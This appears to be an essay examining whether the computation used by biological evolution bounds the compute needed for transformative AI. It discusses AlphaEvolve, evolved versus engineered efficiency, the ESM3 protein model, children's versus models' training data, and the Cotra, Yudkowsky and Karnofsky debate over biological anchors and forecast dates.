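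In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 such searches by four systems, each search lasting 100 rounds. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had previously deleted. A system can thus repeat itself even with a complete record of its past attempts, much as the same failed mutations keep recurring in evolution.

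The successful lines of descent were also very short, with a median of six steps from the initial program to the best one for the mathematical problems and four for the programming problems. Natural selection built brains over about 100 million generations, and most steps probably made little difference. A search that reaches its best result in six steps must be making much larger changes, which it can do because the language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code.

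People also decide what to search for. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the mathematical problems to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the best known value from 0.3521 to 0.3482. AlphaEvolve, working on the original version, had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

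### Is this evolution?

According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve's loop "mimics natural selection", with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator acting as the fitness function. On this reading, evolution is again useful as an outer search. Programs consist of discrete instructions, so developers can rarely use gradients to improve them directly, but they can keep a population of programs, score them and build on the better ones. AlphaEvolve's engineering results show that this method can find improvements experts had missed.

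These systems can also be read as showing how far directed search has moved from natural selection. Unlike natural mutations, a language model's changes are based on the problem and the scores of earlier programs, which give some reason to expect that they will help. They are much more like the changes Turing's experimenter makes after tracing the cause of a weakness than like copying errors in DNA. AlphaEvolve therefore differs from both blind evolution and gradient descent, though it depends on gradient descent to train the model that proposes the changes.

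The first reading is right about the structure of the loop, but the second matters more for estimating compute, because the source of variation largely determines how many candidates a search has to test. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its language models, while FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system with smaller models, used millions.

Those small numbers leave out the computation used to train the models that made the suggestions. Training even the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than sixty times the upper estimate for the whole Lion search. Developers can use one trained model in many searches, but someone starting without one would have to train it first. They would also need the human-written code and mathematics that the model learned from, which came from a much longer search by people. Lion's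 3,000 chip-days likewise exclude the decades of research behind AdamW. The figures measure how much computation it takes to improve on what people already know, and a search that started without that knowledge could need far more.

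## Evolved and engineered products compared

Evolution and engineers have both produced things that fly, pump blood, detect light and compute. These products are easier to measure than the searches that found them. If engineered versions usually fall short of evolved ones by a similar amount, that amount might help predict how AI systems will compare with brains.

### Flight

The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. It measured how far each travels on a kilojoule of energy, and how far one joule carries each kilogram of its weight. Five of the entries give the range:

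| | Metres per kilojoule | Metres per joule for each kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, as published | 1,490 | 111.7 |

The first measure mostly reflects size, because a 747 weighs about half a billion times as much as a monarch. Once we allow for weight, the 747 is three times as efficient as the butterfly and a little over a quarter as efficient as the albatross.

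An earlier version, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, reported that both animals were more efficient than all the machines. In October 2022 the group added the Zephyr, an unmanned solar plane, and concluded that engineers beat evolution by two orders of magnitude on the weight-adjusted measure. That conclusion rests on a mistake in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), which divides the length of a record flight, 56,000 kilometres, by the energy in a single charge of the plane's batteries, although solar panels recharged them every day. It also gives the duration as 26 days, the previous record, but the US Army statement it quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days. If the batteries emptied every night, each joule carried one kilogram about 1.8 metres, and less if we count the power that went directly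 from the panels to the motors. The Zephyr is then slightly less efficient than the albatross, instead of fifty times more efficient.

The albatross's figure is too high as well, because it leaves out the energy the bird takes from the wind. In still air, 2.2 metres per joule would require a glide ratio (metres forward for each metre of height lost) of about 22 and muscles that turned all food energy into work. Albatrosses have roughly that glide ratio, but muscles convert at most about a quarter of food energy. Measurements of gliding birds in general are too uncertain to show whether any species is more efficient than a comparable drone.

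Engineers didn't have to copy birds in detail to build planes that flew. They used fixed wings and propellers, without fully understanding how birds fly. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that in the late nineteenth century nobody understood how buzzards soared without flapping, and that the theory of flapping flight is still incomplete. According to data his research assistant collected on early engines, powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle.

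Kokotajlo argues that a stronger engine makes the design problem easier. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each part works only if its design is among the best 10% of options. A random design then succeeds about once in 10^10 tries. If extra power makes half of the options for each part good enough, a random design succeeds about once in 1,000 tries.

He thinks the same could be true of brains. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain could do everything a person does, evolution would still have produced a smaller and more intricate brain, because food and the birth canal limit brain size and a longer childhood gives predators more time. Some of the brain's complexity may also make people want what helps them reproduce, which a designer of AI has no reason to copy. So if brains have an important feature that AI lacks, that is little evidence that AI needs it. A critic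 has to show that the feature is necessary and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it.

A powerful engine was not enough, though. Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft had an engine that produced several times more power for its weight than the Wright brothers' engine, but the aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice. The Wrights, who had worked out how to control a plane in the air, flew nine days after the second crash. Kokotajlo could reply that this supports him, since he claims only that engines determined the decade of the invention, while insight determined who made it. He calls the case weak evidence and says he would like to know whether flight is typical.

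### Organs, cameras and chips

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised Cotra, had already made a rough comparison across several technologies. His estimates, in the form Cotra used, were that engineered versions take about 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts and cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

Many of the inputs are guesses. A dialysis machine uses two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, an average of roughly 150 watts. Christiano assumed that kidneys use half a watt, in proportion to their share of the body's mass, and so estimated that the machine is two to three orders of magnitude less efficient. But kidneys use about six watts, far more than their share by mass, so the gap is closer to a factor of 25.

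The manufacturing gaps are even less certain, because he converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour. This counts wages, profits and research spending as electricity use, while the figures for organisms include only food energy. By this method, a solar panel takes about 4,000 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants. Studies that add up the energy actually used to make panels put the time at about a year. Panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but they take far longer to recover the energy used to make them.

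For computing, Christiano compared the brain with the V100, a graphics processor from 2017. The V100 delivered about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second on 300 watts. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts would be 300 times as efficient. He lowered his estimate of the gap to one or two orders of magnitude, partly because the brain probably needs less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about five times as much computation per watt as the V100.

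In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used comparisons between evolved and engineered products to judge how AI designs would compare with the brain's. TAI is transformative AI, software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate was that a transformative model would run on 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain. She used the same uncertain factor when she turned her evolution estimate into a probability distribution.

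David Schneider-Joseph objected to this in a comment on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. He quoted Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one order. He said that most of the comparisons behind it had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040. Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

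The objection is a good one, because Cotra's forecast depends on a figure for a particular year. She starts from the compute required with 2020 algorithms and lets it fall as they improve. If the requirement halves every two and a half years, the same estimate for 2000 would have fallen by a factor of 256 by 2020. We can't infer how good learning algorithms were in 2020 from dialysis machines, though the comparisons may still show that machines can be useful while much less efficient than their natural counterparts.

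### Why efficiency does not reveal the cost of the search

We can't infer from a product's efficiency, even when it is measured accurately, how much searching it took to find that product. A lock opens with the same turn of the dial whether a person tried 5,000 combinations first or read the right one on a slip of paper. The Wright Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross for its weight, but the Wrights needed only a few years to design it. It doesn't follow from the gap in efficiency that the two searches differed by a factor of fifty, or even that either search achieved more for the effort.

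To compare how much computation evolution and machine learning need, one has to look at the searches themselves. Cotra does this with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the computer game *StarCraft II* at the level of the best human players. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which all the nervous systems in her estimate perform in about a hundredth of a second. If ability depended only on the amount of computation used, AlphaStar would be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She concludes that machine learning has made substantial progress on skills such as recognizing objects and controlling movement with vastly less computation than evolution used.

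AlphaStar has a much narrower range of abilities than most animals, however, and it began by imitating recorded games between people. The 10^23 FLOP therefore covers only part of the search, because the rest took place in the brains of human players.

### Proteins from the laboratory and from a model

Proteins show this kind of inheritance more clearly, because natural selection and engineers work on the same molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids of twenty common kinds, and their order largely determines what the protein does.

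In directed evolution, biologists copy a protein's gene with random errors, put the copies into bacteria, measure the proteins the bacteria make, and use the best as the parent for the next round. In 1993 Keqin Chen and Frances Arnold reported that several rounds of this method had made an enzyme 256 times as active in a solvent where it normally works badly. In 1996 Willem Stemmer's group recombined mutants of green fluorescent protein (GFP), which makes some jellyfish glow. After three rounds, bacteria with the new version glowed 45 times as brightly as those with a standard one, because of three changed amino acids.

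Mutations in these experiments arise regardless of whether they are useful, as they do in nature. Biologists save time by choosing what to select for, starting from a protein that already works, and staying close to that protein. A laboratory can test all 4,351 possible single changes to a protein of 229 amino acids one by one, but there are more than 10^13 combinations of four changes. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that researchers using newer laboratory methods and machine learning have found working GFPs that differ from natural ones in up to 20% of their sequence.

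ESM3 is a language model trained on billions of natural proteins and hundreds of millions of computer-predicted examples. It learned to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and described function. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. For the GFP experiment, the team used a version with seven billion parameters. They gave it seven amino acids from a natural GFP and the positions of sixteen near the part that glows, and had it generate the rest.

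The model produced tens of thousands of candidates, and the team used computed scores to choose which to make. The first laboratory test, on a 96-well plate, yielded a protein very unlike any in nature but fifty times dimmer than natural GFPs. The model then revised that sequence, and the second plate contained esmGFP, which is about as bright as natural GFPs. It differs from its closest known relative, TagRFP, at 96 of its 229 positions (58% identity). TagRFP is itself a laboratory version of a sea-anemone protein.

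The company describes this as equivalent to more than 500 million years of evolution. The team calculated the figure in three steps:

1. They took the main GFP from each of six coral species whose family tree has known dates.
2. For each pair, they plotted how similar the proteins are against the time separating the species, counted as twice the time since their last common ancestor. They fitted a straight line through the point where identical proteins are separated by zero years.
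3. They read off the time that corresponds to 58% identity.

Because this counts the time along both branches, the result corresponds to two species that split about 250 million years ago. It also measures how different two sequences are, not how hard it was to get from one to the other. Corals were under no pressure to make their GFPs different. Their proteins drifted apart while still glowing, and much of that change may have been useless. A team that set out to find a distant GFP by directed evolution would not need 500 million years, though nobody knows how long it would take.

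ESM3 also depended on evolution. The paper *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* describes its method as training "at scale on evolutionary data". Natural protein sequences have survived an immense number of trials, and their patterns show which combinations of amino acids work. For a smaller, public version of the model, the developers removed viral proteins from the training data as a precaution. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell from 0.28 to 0.17, no better than that of a simple table of common substitutions. For other proteins, the correlation barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

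Still, the model generalized from that record to a working protein farther from known ones than earlier engineered GFPs were, and this took fewer than 200 laboratory tests. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's work, because anyone who can sequence DNA can use the results. As with AlphaEvolve, though, the tests and the training compute are only what it took to extend an existing record.

### What children hear and what models read

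Language models also learn from a record, the text that people have written. Recordings in American homes suggest that children hear about two to seven million words a year, so 100 million words is a generous estimate for the first twelve years. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many as that estimate for a child.

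Children also see, touch and act. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text is about the same size. But much visual input is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without sight, so vision probably doesn't explain most of why children need fewer words than models to learn language.

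Another possible explanation is that models learn far more than any child, including dozens of languages, law and organic chemistry. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition held since 2023, tests this by limiting training data to 100 million words or fewer. On the organizers' tests, which concentrate on grammar, the best first-year entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. A network with no built-in grammar can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. However, the winners were trained on the same text many times, and no BabyLM model can discuss a story or plan a day as a twelve-year-old can.

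Children and language models differ much less in computation than in the number of words they learn from. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in twelve years. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, twelve times as much. The child's brain does tens of thousands of times as much computation per word, though most of it has nothing to do with language. Developers have had plenty of text and limited computing power, so they built systems that train on an enormous amount of text and use relatively little computation per word.

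Extra computation can replace some of the missing data. The organizers of the 2024 BabyLM Challenge found that entries that used more training compute generally scored higher on the same amount of text. But Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that while up to four passes over a text help almost as much as new text, further repetition adds hardly anything after dozens of passes. With present methods, a developer can't reproduce a child's abilities just by training a model on as many words as a child encounters, using as much computation as a child's brain performs.

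### What a genome can supply

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals are born with most of their abilities and learn comparatively little. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can stand within hours of birth. On his account, AI researchers are wrong to compare training only with an animal's learning, because evolution has already done much of what training does for an AI system.

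He also pointed out that a genome is too small to list the brain's connections. Identifying one synapse's target among the brain's 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10^14 synapses would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome's 750 megabytes hold 6 × 10^9 bits, about 1/600,000 of that, even if none were needed for the rest of the body. (The three gigabytes that Patel mentioned to Karpathy would allow a full byte per letter of DNA.) Selection may have determined only a small fraction of the genome's bits.

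The genome can hold only limited information, so evolution must supply rules for growing and adjusting a brain. Detailed innate skills are still possible, because a short rule can produce a large pattern. In 2024 Zador and his colleagues generated the weights of artificial networks from descriptions hundreds of times smaller, and some of these networks performed well before any further training. But people cannot be born with encyclopedic knowledge. Qwen3's training text is nearly 200,000 times the size of the genome, and most of the facts in it are only a few centuries old, too recent for evolution to have encoded.

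Karpathy's comparison of pre-training to a crude form of evolution is only partly right, because pre-training also supplies much knowledge that genes never carried. Karpathy thinks this knowledge can be a handicap, since models rely on what they have memorized. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls the cognitive core, the part responsible for thinking and learning.

### A cheap inheritance or a missing ability

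One reading of the data gap is that developers use the results of evolution and culture with a tiny fraction of the computation that produced them. People had to evolve, invent writing and discover calculus before anyone could write a calculus textbook for a model to train on. If writing takes two seconds of brain activity per word, producing 27 trillion words took about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 10,000 times the computation used to train the largest Qwen3 model on them. This figure is rough because other models wrote some of the text and some of it is duplicated. On this reading, evolution's 10^41 FLOP is a poor guide to training compute, because developers can use what evolved brains produced without evolving the brains again.

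The other reading is that models need so much text because they lack evolution's way of learning a great deal from little experience. Under Cotra's evolution hypothesis, training must rediscover an ability like this. Human writing contains the results of that ability but may not show how it works, just as a library of finished proofs leaves out most of the failed attempts.

Kokotajlo gives the strongest argument he can find that it matters whether AI needs more data than people to learn. The jobs that would transform the world, such as running companies or designing new chips, provide little data. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes, and the world would change before it had learned enough. Larger networks learn from fewer examples, but on the current trend they would still need more than people do after growing by several more orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo does not accept the argument,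 partly because he has not checked its claims. He also suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds.

The comparison with flight is less reassuring here than it looks. An inefficient plane can carry more fuel, and developers can give an inefficient learner more text if that text exists. But there may be no more text about a new company or an unfamiliar machine for the system to learn from.

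The seriousness of the gap also depends on what we compare with a childhood. If pre-training stands in for evolution as well as for growing up, it is unsurprising that it requires so much text, and the fair test is how quickly a trained model learns something new. Trained models can often follow a new notation or rule after a few examples in a prompt. Making a lasting change to a model's parameters usually takes many more examples than a person would need, but this shortfall is much smaller than a factor of 270,000.

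Text therefore explains much of how AI developers got so much ability without rerunning evolution. The shortfall in learning is real, but its importance is uncertain and it can be reduced. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train on a fixed 200 million tokens with no limit on computation. By using larger networks, stronger penalties on large weights and groups of models that pool their predictions, they matched what standard training would achieve with about five times as much text. They found these improvements through ordinary experiments on networks that developers already knew how to train.

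## What the differences do to forecasts based on evolution

If ordinary experiments can make networks learn more from the same text, developers may be able to match evolution's results with far less computation than evolution used. The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster uses the 10^41 FLOP figure.

### An estimate, a bound or no evidence

Suppose a lost hiker takes ten hours to find a mountain hut. If a second hiker is equally lost, ten hours is a reasonable guess for her too. If she has a map, ten hours is a poor guess but a fairly safe upper limit. If she is crossing a lake by boat, the first hiker's time is hardly evidence of how long she will take.

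Forecasters can treat evolution's total of 10^41 FLOP in three ways. They can use it as a central estimate, in which case the true requirement for AI is as likely to be higher as lower. They can use it as a soft upper bound, in which case the requirement is probably lower, by an unknown amount. Or they can ignore it as irrelevant to AI.

Engineers' advantages over natural selection make 10^41 FLOP less credible as a central estimate but more credible as an upper bound. If engineers search a thousand times as efficiently as natural selection, the central estimate should fall to 10^38 FLOP, leaving a thousandfold margin below the bound. Corrections for luck or for a simulated environment raise the amount of compute that a rerun of evolution might take, so they reduce that margin and can push the total above 10^41.

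Cotra used the figure both as a central estimate and as an upper bound. Within her evolution hypothesis, 10^41 is the middle of the distribution. When comparing hypotheses, she gave about a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis "or something cheaper" would work with 2020 methods, which treats the figure as a bound. A commenter in the discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* noticed that she could have divided the total by the advantage she expected engineers to have, but left it unadjusted as a soft upper bound.

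Cotra didn't lower her evolution-based estimate, partly to make up for computation she hadn't counted. Taking off several orders of magnitude would also have put it below 10^38, her largest estimate for neural networks, which assumes that gradient descent works about as well as it does now. It seemed odd to her that engineers would need less computation than that if their search were no better than natural selection.

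Cotra's 90% rests partly on the advantages engineers have, such as cleaner tests and populations no larger than the search requires. It also rests on the sheer size of a 10^41 FLOP run, which was almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Cotra doubted that even experts could say with confidence that such a run would fail. Their uncertainty is a reason not to rule out success, but only a weak reason to expect it, because they have no experience of such runs succeeding either. She gave a 10% chance that the requirement was higher than all her hypotheses predicted. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

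### Evolution among the other anchors

The evolution anchor is one of six biological comparisons in Cotra's forecast. She weighted each by how likely it was to describe the minimum compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10^27, later 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network doing ten times as much computation per second as the brain, with lessons of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
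| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with lessons of hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with lessons of months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

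A brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 32. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 for the lifetime anchor, partly because neural networks already needed far more experience than a person gets in one life. She then ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and gave less weight to figures between 10^23 and 10^27. She reasoned that some company would probably have trained such a system already if so little compute were enough. This moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

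The neural-network anchors depend on the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience a network needs before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Feedback on a next-word prediction comes in a moment, while feedback on a business plan might take a year. In the medium-horizon case, each lesson, meaning one such stretch of experience, lasts about nine hours, or 3 × 10^4 seconds, for a network running at 10^16 FLOP per second. Her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP therefore implies roughly 10^14 lessons. If each lesson lasted a year, the same number would take about 3 × 10^37 FLOP, close to her long-horizon median.

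Evolution also influences the long-horizon anchor. Cotra set its upper limit at about 32 years, longer than our ancestors took to grow up and reproduce, because an AI might need some ability that natural selection could test only over a whole generation. The genome anchor is based on the same assumption, but also on the assumption that researchers could search a space as compact as DNA. Cotra doubted they could do so soon, partly because a network that did so much computation with so few parameters would be very unlike any they had built.

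The evolution anchor has little effect on the middle of the forecast. If we add up the weights from the lowest median to the highest, the halfway point falls in the medium-horizon group, which covers 35% to 65% of the cumulative weight. If a sceptic cut evolution's weight from 10% to 3% and shared the other 7 points among the five lower anchors in proportion to their weights, that group would cover 38% to 71% and still contain the halfway point. Evolution's weight mainly affects how much probability remains for very large requirements and late dates. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's earlier essay on the report, Cotra's overall forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

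### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in an imagined dialogue published in 2021. One character calculates that evolution used 10^43 operations. This is an older estimate that Yudkowsky remembered only roughly, and it is a hundred times Cotra's. Yudkowsky replies that people who invent AI designs will use computation so differently from evolution that the comparison is pointless, and that the number is "just not a relevant fact".

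Yudkowsky supports this with an analogy to electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this comparison is silly because we know how differently cells and chips use energy. He thinks comparing computation looks more sensible only because we know so little about how brains use computation, or how a future AI will.

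Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation that commissioned Cotra's work, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had matched insects' abilities when it used about as much power as an insect, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation comes close to meeting these conditions.

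That is a reasonable defence of comparing a network with a brain of similar size, but a weaker defence of forecasting from evolution's total computation. As the comparison with AlphaStar showed, a system's ability can be far out of proportion to its training computation, measured as a share of evolution's.

Karnofsky's main reply, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, is that 10^43 is still relevant as a bound, even though people can reasonably reject it as a median. He thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Cotra's method does not assume that developers will follow the route it describes, because if that route becomes affordable by a certain year, they will probably have taken it or a cheaper one by then.

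In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes to critics that anyone is unlikely to build transformative AI by brute trial and error, and that computing power may not be the only obstacle. But on Cotra's projections, developers could afford as many computations by 2100 as all animals in history have performed, so he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. After allowing for the burden of proof on such a large claim, he puts the chance that it will arrive by 2100 at about two in three.

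A bound on compute bounds the dates only if developers have everything else they need. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that training data and environments could be a worse bottleneck than chips, since nobody knows what an AI would have to practise on to become generally intelligent. Another answered that companies could hire thousands of people to build environments. A third suggested that competition between AIs might be challenging enough without copying the details of nature, though it would take a lot of computation. None of them had evidence that such competition would produce general intelligence. This gap is serious for the evolution anchor, because a rerun of natural selection consists largely of its environment.

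### Is the objection about efficiency or comparability?

Yudkowsky's argument has two parts, one about efficiency and one about comparability. First, he describes the evolutionary figure as a predictable overestimate, because rerunning evolution appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind. Anyone who accepts this should lower their central estimate and be more confident in the upper bound. Second, he says that evolution and research are too different for the resources used by one to be a guide to the resources needed by the other.

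A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* thought Karnofsky had answered only the claim about efficiency. On the commenter's reading, evolution and research follow different paths through the space of possible minds and may not even be heading for the same part of it. Karnofsky was assuming that research follows the same path or a faster one, which is what Yudkowsky disputed. Anyone who predicts the length of one path from the other has to show that they are connected.

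Another commenter thought the two searches are plainly connected, because AI researchers know about brains and some have deliberately borrowed ideas from them. The first commenter replied that studying the brain and drawing insights from it is nothing like the way evolution found it. Both points are fair. Borrowing from brains makes the products more likely to be alike but the searches less alike, because an engineer who copies a finished design skips most of the search that found it.

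Another reply in the thread argued that even when two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that one will need no more compute than the other did. This is right as far as it goes, because a bound requires only a reason to think that engineers won't need more compute than evolution did, while a central estimate requires some idea of the ratio between the two amounts.

Yudkowsky's objection affects these two reasons differently. One is a judgment that people search at least as well as natural selection, which has little support if the two searches really have nothing in common. The other is that engineers could always fall back on rerunning evolution. This survives the objection because it doesn't require their usual methods to resemble natural selection. But it does require the rerun to work, and the estimate of 10^41 FLOP leaves out the animals' surroundings and holds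 only if Earth was not unusually lucky.

The commenter who argued that the paths differ accepted this fallback in principle. If someone could work out how much computation it would take to simulate evolution in enough detail, that would be an upper bound on the computation needed for AI. But the commenter thought the number was so large and uncertain that it made no difference to timelines. This is a weaker claim than saying that evolution is no evidence at all, so the two sides disagree mostly about how useful a very loose bound is.

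Yudkowsky's direct reply to the idea of a soft bound was about neural networks. Writing before anyone had seen GPT-4, he doubted that the design behind GPT-3 could produce human-level intelligence at any scale, and suspected that it would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. Networks trained by gradient descent have since gone well past that level. Their progress weakens his case against the neural-network anchors, though it isn't a clean test of his claim about GPT-3's exact design, because developers have also added training methods that GPT-3 did not use. It has no direct bearing on whether rerunning evolution would work.

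He also offered a compromise to people who insist on using biology: they could treat evolution's total computation and that of a single brain as two ends of a scale, with the requirement for AI moving towards the brain as researchers learn more. He roughly estimated that gradient descent had already moved it ten orders of magnitude, though the mathematics of gradient search doesn't supply that figure. He didn't think this approach would give reliable dates. But it is a better use of evolution than a fixed central estimate, because it accounts for the requirement falling over time.

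### Turning the bound into a date

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure for evolution is 2 × 10^14 times as large.

Forecasters usually estimate when such a gap will close by projecting *effective compute*, which multiplies the growth in physical computation by the growth in what each FLOP achieves. Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude (10^0.556 ≈ 3.6). At that rate, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude would close in about 26 years. The growth measured more recently is 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which would close the gap in about 14 years.

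Each tenfold advantage over evolution removes one order of magnitude from the gap, which saves 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate. The table shows the effect of two of the savings that Shulman and Bostrom considered, and of the high figure for simulating every worm's surroundings.

| Assumption | FLOP required | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
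| Surroundings simulated separately for each worm | 10^48 | 2063 | 2046 |
| Evolution's total | 10^41 | 2051 | 2039 |
| Engineers save 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 2042 | 2034 |
| Engineers save 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 2033 | 2029 |

The dates in the table show when a training run would reach a given size, not when AI would arrive. If engineers needed a little over 14 orders of magnitude less compute than evolution, Grok 4 would already have used enough. Nobody knows how much less they need, so evolution's total is compatible with almost any date in the table or before it.

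The starting point also needs adjusting, because Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms and Grok 4 benefited from five years of improvement. If algorithms improved threefold each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and at the faster rate the gap closes in 2037 instead of 2039. At the slower rate, with algorithms improving by 30% a year, the gap closes only one year earlier, in 2050.

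Neither rate is likely to last until the gap closes. In the faster case, 14 years of growth would multiply physical computation by about 5 × 10^7. If a run like Grok 4's costs half a billion dollars and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year, chips would provide a factor of about 100. Spending on a single run would then have to grow 500,000-fold, to roughly $250 trillion, which is about twice what the world economy now produces in a year. The slower case would cost nearly 200 times the world's present annual output, because slower algorithmic progress would require more physical computation.

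According to the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, part of the recent growth came from longer training runs. Companies can extend a run from weeks to months, but they can't keep multiplying its length for decades. But growth could speed up for a while if AI systems took over much of the research. Davidson's 2023 version of the model included this possibility, which moved its median date from 2053 to 2043.

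The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain in a different way, because it depends on the task. An improvement that lets a language model learn from less text might not help an evolutionary search, in which case it shouldn't count as progress towards rerunning evolution. The calculation makes sense only if the 10^41 requirement is for a form of training that benefits from the same improvements.

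The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue indefinitely, in which case there will eventually be enough compute even to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's was still useful for calculating the date. This seems right for the lower anchors, which developers may reach within a few years if compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The objection is more serious for the evolution anchor, whose date depends on decades of growth that may not happen.

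### What went wrong with the forecast

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data on recent years and its projections for the next few. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective, uses Crox's results to judge Cotra's forecast as well. Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%, a threefold improvement.

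Physical computation grew 3.6 times a year, as fast as the forecast for physical and algorithmic growth combined. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to that forecast, the forecast for physical growth must have been about 2.8 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, underestimating algorithmic growth accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the combined forecast of 3.6 and the actual figure of 10.7.

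Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved.

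Cotra's adjustment was reasonable in principle but went in the wrong direction. Halving every 16 months means a 1.7-fold improvement each year, while a threefold annual improvement means halving in less than eight months. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made, while the most capable models still had much more room for them. Other forecasters who thought Cotra too pessimistic also underestimated the rate of improvement. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* suggested a halving time of 1.3 to 2.3 years, or at most a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

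About twelve orders of magnitude separated GPT-3 from the middle of Cotra's range. Closing that gap takes about 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year and 12 years if it is 10.7 times. That ten-year difference is much larger than any she could have produced by changing the weight she gave to evolution. Crox found that Davidson's model, rerun with Epoch's growth rates, predicted artificial general intelligence in 2030.

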